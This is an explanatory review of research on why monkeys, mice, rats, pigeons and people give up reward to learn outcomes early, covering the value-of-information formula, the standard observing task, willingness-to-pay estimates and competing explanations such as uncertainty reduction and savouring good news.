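# Why animals and people value information they cannot use

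## Information that cannot change the outcome

Information is non-instrumental when the chooser cannot use it to change what they will receive. A familiar example is the result of an election after the polls have closed. *Neural circuitry of information seeking* (Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, 2020) describes a voter who knows they can no longer affect the result and plans to get a good night's sleep, but stays up watching television to learn the result as soon as it comes out.

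Researchers have mostly studied this desire for information in a narrower setting, where the information is about a reward of water, food or money that chance has already decided but that has not yet been delivered. People and several other animals want this information early and will accept less reward to get it. Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, found that people and monkeys trade off information and reward in very similar ways. Ordinary decision theory cannot explain this trade-off, because it assigns zero value to information that cannot be used.

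### What usable information is worth

A surgeon who does not know whether a tumour is malignant may order a biopsy before deciding whether to operate. The biopsy is worth its cost if the result could change the decision. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, use this case to introduce the instrumental value of information, which is the gain in expected payoff from being able to choose after seeing a signal instead of before. In symbols, with *a* for the available acts, *s* for the possible signals and *u* for the payoff:

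value of information = E_s [ max_a E(u | a, s) ] − max_a E(u | a)

The first term is the payoff of the best act given each possible signal, averaged over all the signals. The second term is the payoff of the single act that does best without any signal.

Suppose someone can take or decline a bet that wins 10 or loses 6 with equal chance. Without knowing the result, they can expect to gain ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2 by taking the bet, which is better than the 0 from declining. If they learn the result beforehand, they can take the bet only when it will win, which raises their expected gain to ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The information is therefore worth 5 − 2 = 3, and buying it makes sense only at a price below that.

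Now suppose that the bettor has already placed the bet and cannot withdraw it. Only one act remains, so the signal cannot change the best act. The expected payoff is 2 with or without the signal, so the knowledge is worth 0, even though the clairvoyant is as accurate as before and removes just as much uncertainty.

Information can also be worthless while the choice is still open. If a tipster is right 60 per cent of the time, a bet the tipster warns against still has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and its expected payoff is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 0.4. The bettor should therefore take the bet whether the tip is encouraging or discouraging. The tips reveal something about the outcome, but they are worth nothing because they never change the decision. If the tipster is right 80 per cent of the time, the bettor should decline after a warning, and by the same arithmetic the tips are worth 1.4.

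Once a bet is locked in, someone who cares only about expected reward has no reason to prefer knowing the outcome to not knowing it when knowing is free, and should refuse to pay even a penny to find out. The refusal to pay is the more useful prediction for experimenters, because an indifferent chooser might pick free information for a trivial reason, such as a habit of choosing the left-hand option, whereas a chooser who regularly pays for it is giving up reward to get it.

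### The standard task and how to read a price from it

The usual experiment reproduces the locked-in bet in a form an animal can learn. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes about the simplest version of the task. A fish swims to a starting position, and a patch of visual noise appears on each half of a screen. The fish chooses a patch by swimming to its side. A coloured circle immediately replaces the patch and stays on the screen for five seconds, after which a food pellet either drops or does not.

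Both sides offer a one-half chance of a pellet after the same five-second wait, and they differ only in what the coloured circles mean. On one side, the informative option, a pellet always follows one colour (the good-news cue) and never follows another (the bad-news cue). On the other side, the uninformative option, a pellet follows each of two further colours half of the time. The fish chooses a side before it sees any circle, and nothing it does during the five seconds affects whether it gets a pellet. The goldfish showed no preference for either side, unlike several species of mammals and birds.

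Much of the design serves to rule out simpler explanations. The uninformative option has its own coloured circles, so a liking for coloured circles cannot produce a preference. On many trials only one option is available, so the animal has to learn what each one does; the goldfish had fifteen days of these forced trials before their first free choice. The experimenters must also make sure that the information is useless. A monkey that knows a large drink is coming might get its mouth ready and enjoy the water more. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, addressed this by adding a second cue that revealed the size of the drink on every trial, whichever option the monkey had picked. The monkey then had ample time to prepare in either case, and its choice affected only whether it learned the size immediately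 or slightly later. The monkeys still preferred to learn it immediately.

To measure how much a chooser values the information, the experimenter reduces the reward for the informative option until the chooser is indifferent between the two options. Suppose a win on the uninformative option gives 100 drops of water. The experimenter cuts the win on the informative option to 90 drops, then 80, then 70, and records how often the animal picks it at each level. If the animal chooses the two options equally often when the informative one gives 75 drops, it is willing to give up 25 drops, a quarter of the prize, for advance knowledge. Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and their colleagues found a figure of about this size in rhesus macaques, according to the University of Rochester. Hayden compared the monkeys' choice to one between a scratch card and a ticket for a draw after the evening news, with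 any winnings paid at the same time.

An animal that is paying no attention will choose each option about half the time, just as an indifferent one would, so a single point of apparent indifference means little unless choices shift steadily as the animal has to give up more for the information. How the price is charged also matters. Bennett and colleagues offered people a lottery with an even chance of winning 20 cents and charged up to 5 cents for an informative set of cards. They took the charge only out of winnings, so nobody could lose money by looking, and a dislike of losses could not distort the choice. A 5-cent charge therefore cost 2.5 cents on average, out of expected winnings of 10 cents.

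Other experimenters, especially those who work with birds, make the reward on the informative option less likely instead of smaller. The results are striking but harder to interpret, because changing the odds also changes how much information the cue gives. When an option gives a reward only 5% of the time, the animal can already be fairly sure of getting nothing, so the cue removes less than a third as much uncertainty, on the standard measure, as it would if the chance were 50%.

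### Wyckoff's pigeons

The task developed from work by the psychologist L. Benjamin Wyckoff. Theories of how animals learn to tell signals apart assumed at the time that the animal had seen the signals. Wyckoff wanted to study the behaviour that brings a signal into view, such as turning the head or eyes. Because such movements were difficult to record, he gave his pigeons a pedal to stand on instead. In 1952 he named this kind of behaviour an observing response.

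Pessôa and Tomanari (2015), in *Procedimento de Resposta de Observação e Comportamento de Observação*, describe an experiment that Wyckoff reported in his 1951 doctoral thesis but did not publish until 1969. Twenty hungry pigeons faced a disc that they could peck for food. 30-second stretches that could end in food alternated irregularly with 30-second stretches that could not. The disc was white except when a pigeon stood on a pedal, which turned it red or green. For sixteen of the birds, red meant that the current stretch could end in food and green meant that it could not. For the other four, the colours were unrelated to the type of stretch. The pedal had no effect on the order or length of the stretches or the number of meals available. The sixteen birds with meaningful colours came to spend more of their time on the pedal, while the four control birds came to spend less. When Wyckoff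 swapped the meanings of red and green for some of the birds, their time on the pedal dropped, then recovered as they learned the new meanings.

The colours were of some use to these pigeons, which still had to peck for their food and learned to save themselves the trouble when they saw green. Later tasks remove this use by delivering the reward without any further effort. A more awkward problem is that the birds may not have stood on the pedal to see the colours. Hirota (1972), in *The Wyckoff Observing Response*, repeated the procedure with variations and concluded that producing informative colours did not control how long the birds stood there. Pedal time was related to the rate of pecking, and the relationship depended on the pedal's position relative to the disc. Wyckoff's experiment matters today mainly for its design, and the case for the preference rests on later studies.

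That design left psychologists to explain how animals can keep observing when the signals bring them no additional food, a question Dinsmoor (1983) posed in *Observing and conditioned reinforcement*. Economists separately reached a similar question in the 1970s, under the name "temporal resolution of uncertainty", and for decades the two groups took little notice of each other. Researchers who study animal behaviour now often call the task "paradoxical choice" or "suboptimal choice", names that imply the animal is choosing badly.

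### Two ideas from the study of learning

A conditioned reinforcer is a stimulus that animals will work for because it has regularly come with reward. If a click always precedes food, a rat may learn to press a lever that produces only the click. The good-news cue in the standard task is an obvious candidate. How such stimuli work is less settled than this example suggests. In *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, Shahan (2010) points to evidence that changes in conditioned reinforcement do not affect how well a behaviour withstands disruption, a common measure of its strength.

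A reward prediction error is the difference between the value an event reveals and the value expected. Many dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine, appear to signal this difference. According to Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, they fire a burst when an outcome is better than expected, respond little when it is as expected, and briefly stop firing when it is worse.

In the standard task, suppose a reward is worth 1 and no reward 0, so that at even odds the animal expects 0.5. On the informative option, the good-news cue produces a prediction error of +0.5 and the bad-news cue an error of −0.5, and the outcome then produces none. On the uninformative option, the cue produces no error, and the outcome produces +0.5 or −0.5. The errors are the same size and average zero in both cases, but they come a few seconds earlier on the informative option. When the animal learns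 which option is on offer, the error should be the same for either one, because both have an expected value of 0.5. If a neuron responds more strongly to the offer of information, its response must therefore depend on something besides the expected amount of water.

### Neighbouring kinds of curiosity, and four explanations

Exploration can look similar, as when an animal passes up a good feeding site to try an unfamiliar one. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, class this as instrumental because the immediate loss can lead to better choices later. The cue in the standard task has no such benefit, because it signals the outcome of a single trial, which has no bearing on the next. Animals keep choosing it after hundreds of trials, long after they have learned what each option does.

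A taste for novelty is a separate motive, and it can operate when no reward is expected. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, let Japanese macaques press buttons that made a puppet appear on a touchscreen. The puppet's location was more predictable with some buttons than with others. The monkeys received no reward, but their choices shifted towards the button that was moderately unpredictable. In the standard task, by contrast, the animals know the cues well and a reward is always at stake.

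People want answers to quiz questions that they will probably never use, and Bromberg-Martin and Monosov suggest that similar brain mechanisms may underlie this curiosity and monkeys' preference for advance information about rewards. But a quiz answer is not good or bad news about a coming reward, so an explanation that depends on such news could be right about the monkeys without explaining why people want quiz answers.

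There are four main explanations of the preference, and more than one may be true of the same animal. One is that knowing is itself a reward, so the animal seeks an end to uncertainty much as it seeks water. Another is that the animal is working for the good-news cue, a conditioned reinforcer that attracts it more than the bad-news cue repels it. A third is that choosers care about how the wait feels, and early news lets them savour a coming reward at the risk of dreading a disappointment. The fourth is that the preference is useful in the wild, where an animal that learns early that no food is coming can leave and search elsewhere, and that it persists in laboratories where the animal cannot leave.

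## What monkeys, people and other animals give up to know early

All four explanations have to account for the same choices. Nobody had rigorously tested monkeys for a preference for early information until Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka trained two male rhesus macaques to choose between coloured targets on a screen by looking at one. Each choice led to a drink of water that was equally likely to be big (about a millilitre) or small (0.04 millilitres). If the monkey looked at the informative colour, it saw either a cross, which meant a big drink, or a wavy pattern, which meant a small one. If it looked at the other colour, it saw one of the same two shapes, but the shape didn't indicate the size of the drink. In either case, the drink came a little over two seconds later.

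Both monkeys strongly preferred the informative colour after a few days of training. Monkey Z chose it about 80 per cent of the time and monkey V nearly always, each making roughly 150 choices a day. Choosing it brought them no extra water. They made errors on fewer than 2 per cent of trials with either target, so they did not get more water from the informative colour by completing more of those trials.

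Macaques often gamble when they have the chance. In earlier experiments that Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka discuss, they chose a drink of variable size over a fixed one. They apparently accept risk, but when they cannot avoid it, they want to know the result as soon as they can.

### Getting ready to drink

The monkeys could in principle have been using the information to prepare their mouths for the water, an objection that Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka trace to a 1955 paper by the psychologist C. C. Perkins. They addressed it with the second task, in which a later cue appeared on every trial, 1.5 seconds before the water. With less than about 0.75 seconds' warning, a monkey might not have time to recognise the cue and react to it, while with more than about two seconds, monkeys start to mistime their preparations. The water also ran straight into the monkeys' mouths, so they did not have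 to lick a spout.

If the monkeys preferred early information because it helped them prepare, their preference should have shrunk once both options gave them enough time to prepare. It stayed about as strong as before. Monkey V's result is weaker evidence, because that monkey had chosen information almost every time and its preference could have weakened without changing its choices. Monkey Z had chosen information less often, so a weaker preference would more likely have shown in its choices. The monkeys might still have gained something from the extra two seconds' notice, but that gain would have to be nearly as large as the gain from having any notice at all, which is hard to believe.

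The second task also tested whether the monkeys just had a favourite colour. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka reused colours from a pilot experiment in which the meanings had been reversed. Both monkeys therefore chose the informative colour less than half the time at first, but then came to prefer it. When the experimenters swapped the colours' meanings again, the monkeys switched their preference too.

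The monkeys gave up nothing to get any of this information, so how often they chose it is a poor measure of how much they valued it. An animal that consistently prefers one option, even very slightly, can pick it every time.

### What animals pay

Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin tested how much water macaques would give up to learn the result of a gamble early. The macaques gambled on a video screen, where taller columns of colour stood for more water. According to the University of Rochester, the monkeys gave up as much as 25 per cent of their winnings to learn the result immediately, an amount Hayden called "pretty big".

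The monkeys were also more curious when the columns were taller. This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the idea that knowing is a reward, in which monkeys value only the removal of doubt about winning or losing. A fifty-fifty gamble leaves the same doubt whether the prize is a sip or a mouthful, so the size of the prize should not matter. Either the value of knowing grows with the size of the prize, or something else about the news attracts them.

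Mice also give something up to learn early whether a reward is coming. *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking* (Bussell, Badman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which thirsty mice poked their noses into a central port and smelled an odour that either sent them to one side or left them free to choose. At both side ports they smelled another odour, waited ten seconds, and got water on a quarter of their visits. Only one side's odour revealed whether water was coming.

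The mice took five to eight weeks to learn this, and then chose the informative side 68 per cent of the time. *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) gives the figure as 78 per cent in the version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in July 2026. When the experimenters moved the information to the other port, the mice came to prefer that port.

To measure how much water mice would give up for information, Bussell and colleagues kept the uninformative side at four drops and varied the informative side from one drop to six, with water now coming on half of the visits. They calculated that information was worth 4 to 6 microlitres to the mice, more than half of the water a mouse could expect from a visit. The preference for information weakened as the experimenters shortened the wait, and it had disappeared by the time the wait was down to between one and four seconds, depending on the mouse.

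The researchers see some evidence here that animals dislike uncertainty, since a longer wait means more of it. But a longer wait also gives animals more time to look forward to a drink, which *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, lists as an alternative explanation. The effect of delay alone cannot distinguish between the two.

Rats show a clearer limit on how much food they will give up to know early. In *Paradoxical choice in rats*, Ojeda, Murphy and Kacelnik offered them two options that sometimes delivered food after a fixed delay. One option signalled immediately whether food was coming, while the other left the rat to find out at the end of the delay. The rats gave up as much as 20 per cent of their potential food by preferring the early signal. When that preference would have lost them 60 per cent, they reversed and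 took the option with more food, unlike pigeons and starlings in similar experiments. The reversal is evidence that the rats noticed the difference in food, since they would otherwise have had no reason to switch.

These figures do not show that monkeys are keener on knowing than rats, because each was measured differently. The monkeys' 25 per cent is the largest reduction in reward at which they still chose information. The figure for mice comes from a curve that Bussell and colleagues fitted to the animals' choices, and is a share of the water expected on an average visit, counting both wins and losses. The point at which rats had no preference lies somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent. The delays also differ, and at least in mice the delay changes how much they give up. A proper comparison requires similar tasks for each species, such as those that Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues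 gave to 565 people and four monkeys for their 2024 paper.

### What people pay

Bennett and colleagues ran their card lottery with 40 people at the University of Melbourne, then a variation with 40 more. Five cards turned over one at a time while the player waited to learn whether they had won 20 cents. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards a loss. In the other set, the colours were random. Seeing the informative set was free on some trials and cost 1, 3 or 5 cents on others.

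When the information was free, people chose it on a large majority of trials. They chose it less often as the price rose, and across all four prices they chose it on 44 per cent of trials. On average they gave up 2.9 per cent of the money available to them, and the second group gave up 2.8 per cent. Someone who bought the information at every price would have given up about 11 per cent. The average loss was roughly 30 Australian cents over an hour's session.

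This is a small sum, and the statistical evidence that people deliberately paid it is weaker than it first appears. At each price, Bennett and colleagues tested whether people bought information more than zero per cent of the time, and occasionally pressing the wrong key would be enough to produce a positive result.

Bennett and colleagues' better evidence comes from comparing two models of the choices. In one, people care only about expected winnings but choose somewhat erratically. In the other, they also dislike the time they spend not knowing, each to a different degree. The second model fitted better for 37 of the 40 people in the first experiment. It also fitted the group better when the researchers left out all the trials on which information was free, so random slips probably don't fully explain the choices.

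In the second experiment, the cards turned over every one, three or five seconds, and people chose the information slightly more often when the cards came quickly. Mice, by contrast, cared more about information when the wait was long. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a mouse smelled the decisive odour at the start of its wait, whereas slower cards also delayed the news. People may prefer to get their news sooner, but the effect of card speed was small enough that Bennett and colleagues wanted it confirmed.

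Rodriguez Cabrero, Zhu and Ludvig (2019), in *Costly curiosity*, found a similar pattern with a much shorter wait. Their players won or lost depending on the pattern of three cards, which they would see after five seconds whatever they did. During the wait, they could choose to find out immediately what the next card was. They did so about 80 per cent of the time when it was free, and they were willing to pay something for it. Unlike Blanchard's monkeys, they were hardly more likely to look when more money was at stake. The two tasks differ in too many ways for this to count as a difference between species, but it is a reason not to assume that higher stakes always make early information more attractive.

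### When people have to learn the price

Experimenters usually tell people how much reward each option gives, but animals have to learn this by trial and error. Animals may give up rewards for information only because they never fully learn how much they lose by doing so. Psychologists have tested this idea by making people learn by trial and error too.

In one such experiment, 47 of the 99 adults online made 60 choices between "Find Out Now" and "Keep It Secret". The first option showed a happy or sad face that revealed the result, and the second showed a confused face. Either way, players waited 20 seconds for their points. They knew that both options won half the time, but nobody told them how much a win was worth. Wins averaged 80 points on the informative option and 120 on the secret one, so choosing to find out early reduced the expected reward by a third. The other 52 adults were a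 control group, who learned about two options with these same payoffs but no advance news.

The control group matters because people who are still learning will sometimes choose the worse option anyway. The odds of choosing it were about 1.8 times as high in the group that got information with it. That estimate was uncertain, ranging from barely any difference to a threefold one, but a second experiment with students found odds about 1.5 times as high. In both experiments people chose the worse option less often as they went on, so they were evidently learning. The second experiment also had a condition in which the informative option gave more reward than the alternative, and there the information made no detectable difference to people's choices.

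The experimenters then asked the players how much a win on each option had been worth. If early news made a win seem larger than it was, players should have overestimated the payoff. In the first experiment, players with information gave much the same answers as those without. In the second, players overestimated the payoff on some measures and underestimated it on others. Misremembering the payoffs therefore does not look like a good explanation of why people give up winnings to know early, although many answers were so far off that a modest bias could have gone unnoticed.

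### Risking a shock for a magic trick

People will also risk pain to learn things they have no use for. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed 32 people videos of magic tricks and asked how curious they were about the secret behind each one. After each video, the participants saw a wheel of fortune and decided whether to gamble. Winning meant they might see the secret after the experiment, and losing meant they should expect an electric shock. The chance of losing ranged from about 17 to 83 per cent. The participants had already felt a sample of the shock and wore the electrodes throughout.

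Participants gambled less as the risk of a shock rose and more when they were curious about the magic trick. On other trials the prize was food, and how much they wanted it affected their decisions in much the same way. The experimenters had asked them not to eat beforehand. In a later brain-scanning experiment with 61 people, some of whom saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks, curiosity still made people more likely to gamble, but the desire for food had a stronger effect.

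Lau and colleagues also tested an alternative explanation, that curiosity makes people underestimate the risk. They asked another 29 people to estimate their chances of winning before each gamble. The estimates tracked the odds shown on the wheel, and curiosity had no detectable effect on them.

This is probably the most vivid demonstration that people will make sacrifices for useless knowledge, but it is only indirectly relevant to the standard task. The secret of a trick is itself the reward and carries no information about whether another reward is coming. The participants were also not choosing between learning something now or later.

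### Did they know that looking would not help?

Some people may assume that information in an experiment is useful, because it usually is in everyday life, or suspect that the experimenter is hiding something. Bennett and colleagues told participants that every outcome was already fixed and that their choice of cards did not affect their chance of winning. Participants who looked at the cards to learn how the lottery worked should have lost interest once they understood it, but people chose the information about as often in the last of seven blocks of trials as in the first. In the experiments with hidden payoffs, players had to answer three questions about the instructions correctly before starting.

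People might also look to find out whether they made a good decision earlier. Bennett and colleagues could rule this out because their players had not picked the lottery. Blanchard's monkeys had picked their gambles, so they might have looked for this reason.

People may still not have believed what they were told. A player might accept that the result was fixed and still feel that watching the cards helped. But that illusion would have to last through an hour of evidence that watching did not help, and be strong enough to make the player spend money to watch.

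Animals can't be told how a task works, so the evidence that they understand it has to come from their behaviour. On the informative side, Bussell's mice waited to lick the spout until they had smelled the odour that signalled the outcome. On the uninformative side, where waiting would have taught them nothing, they started licking straight away. When only one port was available, they also reached the informative one about a quarter of a second faster than the uninformative one. Similarly, how quickly Ojeda's rats responded to each option on its own predicted which they would choose when offered both. These animals had clearly learned what the options offered, but no experiment of this type shows whether an animal can understand that information is useless, rather than merely never finding a use for it.

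### Did they find a use for it anyway?

The mice did have a use for bad news. Once they smelled the odour that meant no water, they nearly always left the port, while on the uninformative side they had to wait in case water came. Leaving did not get them any more water, but it may have spared them a tedious wait. Bussell and colleagues tested whether the mice that left more often also had a stronger preference for information, and found no strong relationship. This test is not very sensitive, because nearly all the mice left nearly all the time and so differed little in how often they left. A version of the task that kept the mice in the port until the end would be more convincing.

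Preparing for the reward is a poor explanation for how much monkeys and rats gave up to get early news. For a monkey that accepts a quarter less water, preparation would have to make each drink worth a third more than the same drink without warning. For a rat that gives up a fifth of its food, it would have to make each meal worth a quarter more. The animals could also make some preparations on the uninformative side, since they knew when the reward would arrive if it came at all. The explanation hardly applies to people playing for money, because they can do nothing to prepare for 20 cents.

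Choosers may also avoid the uninformative option because it is boring. Ulrik Beierholm and Peter Dayan suggested in 2010 that they may disengage from the task when the cues mean nothing, so that the reward at the end of the wait loses some of its value. Bennett and colleagues replaced one of the cards with a white X on about a tenth of the trials, and fined players a dollar if they didn't press a key within 1.5 seconds. Players responded in time to about 97 per cent of the Xs and did equally well with both sets of cards, so they were watching the meaningless cards too. Bennett and colleagues admit that players may have watched those cards with less interest. If Beierholm and Dayan are right, making the X more frequent should weaken the preference for information.

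### People who would rather not know

Individuals vary considerably around the average. Some of Bennett's participants hardly ever chose the information, and others chose it on most trials. For three of the 40, the model that counted only money fit their choices better. Differences among animals are harder to interpret. Four of 33 mice at first preferred the uninformative port, but they stayed on the same side when the experimenters moved the information there, so they probably liked that side.

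Outside the laboratory, people sometimes deliberately avoid information. *The demand for and avoidance of information* gives the example of an employee who could find out what her manager thinks of her. She will want to find out if she expects praise and avoid finding out if she expects criticism, because she will dwell on whatever she learns. If she cannot put the question out of her mind, though, curiosity may drive her to find out anyway. Avoiding the feedback is more striking because it could help her improve.

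People do not always avoid possible bad news. In the experiments in *Curiosity or savouring?*, people were more curious about lotteries with more uncertain outcomes, whether they stood to win or lose money. They were also willing to wait longer to see the outcomes of the more uncertain lotteries. People may have looked because losing a little money in an experiment is easier to face than a manager's low opinion.

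People also avoid information to preserve suspense. Many people who would pay a few cents to learn the result of a card lottery also record football matches and avoid the score until they can watch.

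## The view that knowing is a reward in itself

The most direct explanation of these choices is that people and animals want uncertainty to end, much as they want food or water. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed this in 1957, five years after Wyckoff named the observing response. According to Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, Berlyne suggested measuring uncertainty with entropy, a quantity from Claude Shannon's new theory of information. Entropy depends only on *p*, the probability of each outcome:

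entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Shannon entropy is 0 bits when the outcome is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin, and about 0.54 bits when one of two outcomes has a 12.5 per cent chance.

In their review of curiosity in animals, Ajuwon and colleagues trace the idea that information is a primary reinforcer to Berlyne and a later psychologist, Hendry. Animals work for a primary reinforcer, such as food, without first having to learn that it leads to something else. If information works this way, the good-news cue attracts an animal because it removes uncertainty, so the bad-news cue should attract it too.

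Useless information cannot bring an animal more food, so its value must lie in its effect on the animal's internal state. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov suggest that, because an animal can rarely work out what a particular piece of information will be worth, its brain may bias its estimate towards what information of that kind is usually worth. They compare this to illusions in which people see objects moving more slowly than they are, possibly because most objects in nature move slowly. An animal with this "value illusion" would want information for its own sake, even though it has the desire only because information is usually useful.

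### Writing information into the value of an option

In their 2024 study, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues treated the value of an offer as a weighted sum of its features. In simplified form:

value = a × E + b × U + c × I + d × (I × U)

*E* is the expected reward and *U* is the uncertainty about it. *I* is 1 if the offer is informative and 0 if it is not. The weights differ from one chooser to another:

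- *a* is how much the chooser cares about getting more reward.
- *b* is the chooser's attitude to risk, positive for a gambler and negative for someone cautious.
- *c* is a fixed bonus for an informative offer, however little there is to learn from it.
- *d* is the extra value of information for each unit of uncertainty that it will remove.

The larger the difference in value between two offers, the more reliably the chooser takes the better one.

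The price of information follows from this sum. If two offers have the same expected reward and the same uncertainty, the informative one is worth *c* + *d* × *U* more. Dividing that bonus by *a* converts it into an amount of reward:

willingness to pay = (c + d × U) / a

For someone who cares only about reward, *c* and *d* are both zero. In the purest form of Berlyne's view, *d* is positive but *c* is zero, because information has no value when there is no uncertainty to remove.

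### What 565 people and four monkeys paid

Bromberg-Martin and colleagues estimated these weights by giving people and monkeys nearly the same task. The 565 people each made 150 choices between two offers on a computer screen. Each offer was four stacks of one-cent coins, and the computer paid out one stack at random. The stacks averaged five, six or seven coins. In a safe offer they were all the same height, and in a risky one some were four coins taller than the average and some four coins shorter.

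The colour of an offer showed whether it was informative, and the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours partway through. After choosing an informative offer, people saw a message such as "You won 7 coins!", while the message for an uninformative offer had a question mark in place of the number. The experimenters paid the winnings as a lump sum at the end, so people who chose an uninformative offer never learned what that choice had earned. The monkeys played for juice, with bars in place of coins, and they always saw the result half a second before the juice arrived.

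People chose the informative offer 69 per cent of the time. On average they were willing to give up 1 cent for the information, or 17 per cent of what an average offer paid. One example monkey was willing to give up 0.048 millilitres of juice, or 16 per cent. The figure for Bennett's card players was much lower, but it measured what they actually lost, averaged over every trial, and they always found out in the end whether they had won. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues offered 210 other people a choice between learning the result immediately and learning it about 12 seconds later, and these people also valued the early news.

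How much they would give up for information also depended on how much there was to learn. People would pay 1.06 cents when both offers were risky and 0.72 cents when both were safe, and all four monkeys likewise gave up more reward for information when there was more uncertainty. Uncertainty affected these amounts more than expected reward did, although all the monkeys and nearly all the people gave more weight to expected reward when they valued an offer as a whole.

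The pattern is clearer in the average than in individuals. The estimate of *d* was positive for 60 per cent of people but distinguishable from zero for only 14 per cent of all participants, including a few whose estimates were negative. Each person made 150 choices, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in any one of them. The four monkeys each made thousands of choices, and the effect was clear in all of them.

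### Which kind of uncertainty people pay to remove

The experiment also tested whether entropy is the right measure. For example, two offers can both average six coins, the first with stacks of 2, 2, 10 and 10 coins and the second with stacks of 2, 6, 6 and 10. The second has more entropy (1.5 bits against 1) because it has three possible results instead of two. But it has a lower standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average (2.8 coins against 4), because its results lie closer to the average.

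Both people and monkeys valued information more for the first kind of offer, and standard deviation predicted their choices better than entropy did. They apparently cared more about how wrong their best guess might be, in coins or juice, than about the number of bits. This helps explain why larger prizes made Blanchard's monkeys more curious, since doubling the prize in an all-or-nothing gamble doubles the standard deviation. It fits less well with the results of Rodriguez Cabrero and colleagues, whose card players were hardly more curious when more money was at stake.

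The result counts against Berlyne's original measure, but it does little to rule out the rival idea that choosers want good news. Someone who cares nothing about uncertainty, but enjoys a pleasant surprise twice as much as they dislike an unpleasant one of the same size, would also pay more for news about the first offer. For that offer, the news is equally likely to be four coins better or four coins worse than expected. If each coin of pleasant surprise adds 1 to the value of the news and each coin of unpleasant surprise subtracts 0.5, the news is worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1. For the second offer, the news is no surprise half the time, and the same calculation gives 0.5.

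Results from Bromberg-Martin and colleagues are good evidence against theories in which the same tendency to give good outcomes extra weight produces both a love of gambling and a love of information. If those theories were right, people who avoid gambles should not give up anything for news about them. Most people in the study avoided risk and most of the monkeys sought it, yet both species valued information more as uncertainty rose. The same was true on average of people who avoided risk, people who sought it and people with no clear leaning. The results do not rule out that a chooser gives extra weight to good news but not to good outcomes when picking a gamble.

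### Uncertainty and good news in the same chooser

Experiments that vary the odds of winning can separate the desire to resolve uncertainty from the desire for good news, because uncertainty is greatest at even odds while the chance of good news keeps rising with the chance of a win. In one such experiment, 26 young adults won 10 cents if most of a set of nine cards were the winning colour. After seeing some of the cards, they could squeeze a handgrip to reveal the rest or wait to learn the result. The required squeeze ranged from minimal to a large fraction of each person's maximum. Effort works better than money here because a small charge in cents can deter people almost as much as a larger one.

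People chose to see the cards less often as the effort increased, and most often when the result was most uncertain. They were also keener to look when they were likely to win. The model that best fitted their choices included a value for reducing uncertainty and a separate preference for good news. It also accounted for differences in how people judged uncertainty, so that a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of winning could seem nearly as uncertain as a fifty-fifty one to one person, and almost settled to another.

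Monkeys show the same mixture even when nobody has trained them to look. In *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand*, Li, Daddaoua and colleagues (2022) showed two monkeys a cue that meant a 0, 50 or 100 per cent chance of a reward. The monkeys could then uncover a second cue by keeping their eyes on the patch that hid it. The second cue revealed the outcome after a 50 per cent cue but added no information after the other two. The reward came at the same time whether they looked or not.

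Both monkeys uncovered the second cue more often when a reward was certain than when it was impossible, which suggests a liking for good news. But at 50 per cent they uncovered it more often than they would have if their interest had simply risen steadily with the odds. This extra interest appeared in all 68 sessions. Uncertainty had more influence on one monkey and good news on the other, although both had the same training. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov describe similar differences among people and conclude that explaining the value of information requires a hybrid theory. Few researchers now think that ending uncertainty is the only motive.

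### Paying to see what might have been

In all these experiments the information was about a reward still to come, so the cues may have become attractive because they were associated with it. Wang and Hayden avoided this in *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes* (2019) by offering macaques information about what they would have won if they had chosen differently. No reward depended on this information. The macaques gave up some of their drink to see it, and they gave up more when the outcome of the option they had turned down was more uncertain, as measured by its entropy.

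Wang and Hayden had proposed three conditions for calling an animal curious. It must give up reward for information, the information must have no immediate use, and the amount of reward it gives up must depend on how much information there is. Their macaques met all three. This is probably the best evidence that monkeys value knowledge even when it does not tell them about a coming reward. However, a picture of a large prize might keep some of its appeal even when the monkey has missed the prize. That could explain why a monkey likes to look, but it would not by itself explain why the monkey gives up more reward when there is more information.

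People also pay to find out what they missed, and finding out makes them feel worse. FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama (2021), in *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity*, used a game in which players earn money by inflating a balloon but lose it if the balloon bursts before they stop. Across five experiments with 150 adults, players paid to learn how much they could have won. Learning this made them regret their decision, and it did little to improve their later play or even harmed it. A further experiment with 361 adults and a later brain-imaging study, *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, gave the same result.

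### Is uncertainty unpleasant, or is learning pleasant?

The idea that knowing is a reward combines two claims. The first is that uncertainty is unpleasant and information relieves it. Bennett's model, in which people dislike the time they spend not knowing, is an example. The second is that learning is pleasant, so an animal might accept uncertainty in order to resolve it. Ajuwon and colleagues think both claims are probably true.

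Choices in the standard task cannot show whether early news is valued because uncertainty is unpleasant or because learning is pleasant. The two explanations differ in how they value three offers with the same expected reward: a sure payment, a gamble with early news and a gamble without it. If uncertainty is unpleasant, early news can at most remove the unpleasantness, so the gamble with news is worth about as much as the sure payment and the gamble without news is worth less. If learning is pleasant, the gamble without news is worth about as much as the sure payment and the gamble with news is worth more. Both explanations predict a preference for the gamble with news over the one without, and the standard task measures only this preference.

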